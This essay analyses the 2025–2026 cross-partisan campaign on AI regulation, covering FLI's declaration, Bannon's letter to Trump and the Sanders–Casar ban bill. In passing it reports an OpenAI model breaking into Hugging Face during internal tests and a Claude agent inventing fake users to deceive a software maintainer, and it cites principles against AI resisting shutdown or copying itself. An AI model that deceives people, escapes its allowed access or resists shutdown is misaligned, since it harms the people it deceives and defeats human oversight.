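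Bannon suspected that the executive order had not been abandoned. On 3 December he gave it what The Verge called a "massive segment" on *War Room*, hoping to repeat the summer's campaign. Allen posted that handing control of AI to technology companies and an ineffective Congress "would be a disaster for the President". Trump signed the order on 11 December. According to the law firm DWT (2025), its purpose is to help America win the AI race by pre-empting or penalising burdensome state regulation. The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* reports that Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state laws, and told Sacks and Michael Kratsios to recommend federal legislation overriding them.

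The order was weaker than the measure Congress had refused to pass, because a president can't repeal a state law by himself. DWT expected states to contest any concrete steps. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quotes Trump promising a national framework that would protect children, respect copyright, prevent censorship and safeguard communities. None of these promises concerns loss of control, but the first three address complaints that Mike Davis, the conservative lawyer who recruited Bannon in June, had made against the earlier clause. So the populist right had probably changed how the White House argued for pre-emption, even though it couldn't prevent the order.

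Bannon blamed Sacks rather than Trump. He told Axios that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress and was now misleading the president. Florida governor Ron DeSantis and Missouri senator Josh Hawley also objected to the order, but The Hill, quoted by Raw Story, reported that unhappy Republicans were holding back from criticising Trump directly. Blaming an adviser spares listeners from choosing between Bannon and the president, but it was less convincing this time because Trump himself had publicly backed a ban on state laws.

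Opposition inside the party went beyond Bannon's circle. In January 2026 a White House correspondent told him on *War Room* that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI, and that three of them were united against the one that wanted faster development (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Their shared demand, that states keep the power to regulate AI, was much milder than a prohibition, and most of the arguments were about children, jobs and copyright. It is unclear whether Beck took part in this dispute.

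### The meeting in New Orleans

FLI tried to turn the list of signers into something more lasting. In January 2026 it gathered about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and progressive organisers. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) puts the meeting early in the month, but the agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), gives the dates as 26–28 January and is the more reliable source.

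Max Tegmark invited Allen, who had also attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. By March Allen had left *War Room* for Humans First, a campaign group that Nguyen calls nonpartisan and Axios calls conservative. Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed that AI should not control lethal weapons on its own, that companies should not exploit children's emotional attachment for profit, and that AI should not become a legal person.

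FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry to the meeting. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California had produced 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, said that corporate interests tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. Leaving companies out made agreement easier, but it also meant that nobody at the meeting would have to carry out the principles they agreed on.

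The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI published on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings, and one of the principles repeats the October prohibition with both its conditions. Bannon, Beck and Allen all endorsed it, as did Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Johnnie Moore. New supporters included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers.

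Several of the other principles cover objections that the October statement had left out. A principle against AI monopolies addresses Bannon's concern, and one against "enfeeblement" addresses Beck's worry that people will let their minds weaken. The scientists' concerns are reflected in a rule that AI must not be able to resist shutdown, copy itself or improve itself without human involvement. This rule explains loss of control much better than the October statement did, and it applies to systems well short of superintelligence. Bannon had said almost nothing about machines resisting correction before the October statement, but he has now endorsed a document that treats it as a danger.

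He and Allen also got a line into the preamble about an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, but none of the principles forbids brain implants or gene editing.

Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of those at the meeting. That is less impressive than it sounds, because groups give up little by accepting a principle that addresses another group's worry. Choices are harder when principles conflict. The declaration demands independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems, and it also opposes monopolies. Dean Ball had warned Tegmark that such a review would give a monopoly to whoever passed it. The declaration doesn't specify which principle should give way. The Project Liberty Institute, which endorsed the declaration, noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

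FLI tested the principles in a web-panel survey of 1,004 likely voters. It reports that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe and 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. These answers show that the principles are popular individually, but not which ones voters would give up to get the others or whether AI would change anyone's vote.

Allen told the group that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement, only inspire one. FLI nevertheless did a fair amount to engineer one, choosing the guests, writing the preamble and then paying for an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". As a charity, it can't campaign for candidates, which puts it at a real disadvantage because the AI industry is funding super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

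### Bannon's letter to Trump

In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter that Humans First organised. They asked Trump to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models before companies deploy them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the signers compared such models to nuclear systems and aviation, and named bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets as the main dangers. Amy Kremer, a conservative activist, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also signed. Allen worked for Humans First, but it is unclear whether he or Beck signed.

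"This letter takes us next level," Bannon told Axios. He had already signed two documents calling for a prohibition, nominally a far stronger demand than the licence sought in the letter. He may have meant that the letter made a request Trump could accept or refuse, because it named him, a power he could use and a type of product.

The demand is also weaker than the October statement because it requires approval only before deployment, so a company could build a superintelligence in its own laboratory without asking anyone. This would be adequate if the main danger were a criminal using a released model to design a weapon, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during that summer's internal tests.

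The White House mostly disagreed with the letter. Axios reported that the prevailing view there was still that America would win by regulating lightly and removing most state AI laws. Some officials supported testing, but even they had backed away from making companies wait for government approval.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

By mid-September, fear of AI had become a much bigger subject in Washington. Researchers in Silicon Valley had warned that the newest systems might escape human control, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had promised in an essay to slow down. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI threatens human existence "a hoax" and rejected new federal limits on AI (Shepard and Birnbaum 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). FLI held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington the next day.

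*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that several hundred people came. The programme was as broad as the declaration. Two parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before dying by suicide, the actress Ashley Judd talked about bias against women, and FLI's staff discussed automated weapons and superintelligence.

Bernie Sanders spoke about lost jobs and then about loss of control. Much as the scientists do, he said that AI might surpass human intelligence and "escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders's summary of the risk. He admitted that they had very different opinions of Trump but said they were trying to rise above partisanship. He mainly attacked the companies, which he said wanted the public to carry the risk, "including potential bailouts", while they kept the profits.

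Sanders and Bannon disagreed on China and on who should act at home. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, but Bannon thought legislation would be too complicated and too slow. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said. He was right about the timetable, since the House was about to leave until after the November elections. But executive action depended on Trump, who had called the danger a hoax the day before, and Bannon apparently did not explain how he would change Trump's mind.

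Executive action is also easy to undo. In 2023 Joe Biden used an executive order to make companies report on their most powerful models, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. A law would last longer and could create penalties that a president can't create alone.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event. Republicans in Congress were more cautious. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said lawmakers might "potentially" need to set limits, but he rejected a moratorium because "we will lose the race".

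Hawley went further than Johnson. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, were pressing congressional leaders that same day for a vote on their AI bill. If the bill resembles the one they introduced in September 2025, it would require companies to submit advanced systems to federal testing before release. Hawley's position would then be closer to Bannon's letter than to the October statement.

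### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would turn the statement's main demand into law but make the prohibition permanent, whereas the statement sets conditions for lifting it (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Someone who signed the statement because he hoped superintelligence would one day be built safely would have a good reason to reject the bill.

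The sponsors also want to pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before deploying it. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

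Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The aim is sensible, because waiting until superintelligence exists would be too late. But AI systems can already deceive people, as a Claude agent did when it invented fake users to win over a software maintainer, so a strict regulator could use this rule to ban existing models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

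The bill had some support among employees of leading AI companies, whose industry it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". This support did little to improve its chances in a Republican-controlled Congress. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass and treated it as a guide to how progressives would approach AI before the 2028 presidential election.

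Steinhauser's response is the best available evidence of whether the alliance extended to the bill. He had signed Bannon's letter in May and endorsed the declaration, which included a principle prohibiting superintelligence. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit", but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Bannon's remarks about Congress a week earlier suggest that he would have been lukewarm too.

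At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Bannon has taught his listeners for years to despise globalists, and Trump was applying that label to a policy Bannon had supported by signing the statement.

The table sets out what each step demanded and who took part.

| Step | Main demand | Bannon | Beck | Allen |
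|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption fight, November–December 2025 | Leave states free to regulate AI | Campaigned | Unclear | Commented publicly |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Conditional prohibition, with 32 other principles | Endorsed | Endorsed | Attended the meeting and endorsed |
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Licensing before deployment | Signed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pro-Human Assembly, 15 September 2026 | Stronger safeguards, with no agreed policy | Spoke | Unclear | Unclear |
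| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 23 September 2026 | Permanent prohibition, a pause and licensing | No reported endorsement | No reported endorsement | No reported endorsement |

### Did the alliance help?

Weingarten made the clearest case for the alliance. She said her union could perhaps have pushed the issue of child safety by itself, but could put only so much pressure on lawmakers. If it joined with other unions, churches and people "on the other side of the aisle", she said, lawmakers would become nervous. She called this a "key demanding coalition", meaning political opponents who work together on one set of demands and still disagree about the rest.

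The alliance may also encourage people to speak who would otherwise keep quiet. A Republican who fears that AI safety is a left-wing cause can point to Bannon and Moore, and a Democrat who fears sounding like a crank can point to Rice. FLI originally hoped the October statement would have this effect. Bannon's praise for Sanders shows how far across party lines the alliance could reach, although both men were already outspoken about AI.

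FLI did gain some access to Republicans. It says that in March 2026 DeSantis told Florida's state agencies to work with it to produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This is a real partnership with one of the country's best-known Republican governors, on a subject where voters of both parties want action. But it doesn't involve prohibiting superintelligence, and DeSantis could protect children from chatbots without taking a position on that.

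It is hard to credit the alliance with much more. State attorneys general and Republican governors opposed pre-emption before the October statement, so its December defeat in Congress would quite possibly have happened anyway. Shepard and Birnbaum attribute the anxiety of September 2026 to warnings from AI researchers and to Amodei's essay. The alliance deserves some credit for being ready to use the moment, but it didn't create the anxiety.

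The alliance could make AI safety a factional cause. Bannon's campaign is partly a fight with Sacks over who advises Trump, and a Republican who sides with Sacks on trade or foreign policy might dismiss warnings about AI as another *War Room* grievance. But the fight within the party had been going on since the summer of 2025, and Bannon would have waged it with or without FLI. Prohibition became more partisan when it became a bill, because its two sponsors are among the most left-wing members of Congress. Bannon's signature on the declaration makes the idea harder to dismiss as socialism. The sponsors could have made more use of that by finding a Republican to introduce the bill with them, if one was willing.

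Progressives have a different reason to object, which is that the alliance makes Bannon respectable. He promoted the false claim that Trump won the 2020 election, and he spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. He has also used the language of the Great Replacement to talk about AI. Putting his name beside those of Nobel laureates might persuade people to take his other views seriously.

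Supporters of the alliance can answer that endorsing a sentence doesn't mean endorsing everyone else who endorses it. They can also point out that Bannon already has a large audience, but this only partly answers the objection, because he lacks acceptance outside that audience and sharing a stage with Sanders offers him some. It is hard to measure whether this has helped him politically. A progressive could reasonably risk helping him if the alliance were likely to prevent a catastrophe, and reasonably refuse if it produced only another list of names.

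Critics on the left had complained about FLI's priorities well before Bannon became involved. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for their criticism of large language models, objected that FLI's letter asking for a pause focused on imaginary future machines instead of what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The declaration addresses many of their concerns, with principles on monopoly, liability and shared prosperity. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, signed it, though she had argued in 2023 that the corporations behind AI were a greater danger than conscious machines. Her signature suggests that FLI won over some left-wing sceptics by widening its agenda, even though Bannon had also signed. It is unclear how many others chose not to sign because of him.

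Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America and went to New Orleans, told Nguyen that he could not foresee any political opposition to the declaration from left or right. That may be true of its principles as slogans, but within seven months Trump had called the underlying fear a hoax and Johnson had ruled out a moratorium.

The most damaging criticism is that the alliance lasts only while its demands stay vague. Curi found that speakers at the assembly largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be. The two concrete proposals of 2026 also came from separate sides, with Trump's allies writing the May letter to him and progressives writing the September bill for Congress.

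The declaration kept Bannon, Beck and Rice together even though it is much more detailed than the October statement, so vagueness doesn't quite explain their agreement. It is specific about what AI must never do, but it rarely mentions who should enforce this. The signers disagreed when they had to choose between Congress and the president, or between a treaty with Beijing and an embargo. Blocking a bill doesn't require such choices, so everyone who disliked pre-emption could oppose it for different reasons without agreeing on what should replace it.

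The two proposals also have more in common than their authors advertised. Bannon's letter demands government approval before a dangerous model is deployed, and the Sanders and Casar bill would require approval too. If Bannon would still support licensing in a bill by Sanders, the two could campaign for it together and leave the permanent ban for later. Licensing at release would fall short of what the October statement called for, and it would not satisfy the scientists who fear what a model might do before its release. But Hawley, who has a vote in the Senate, might be able to support it.
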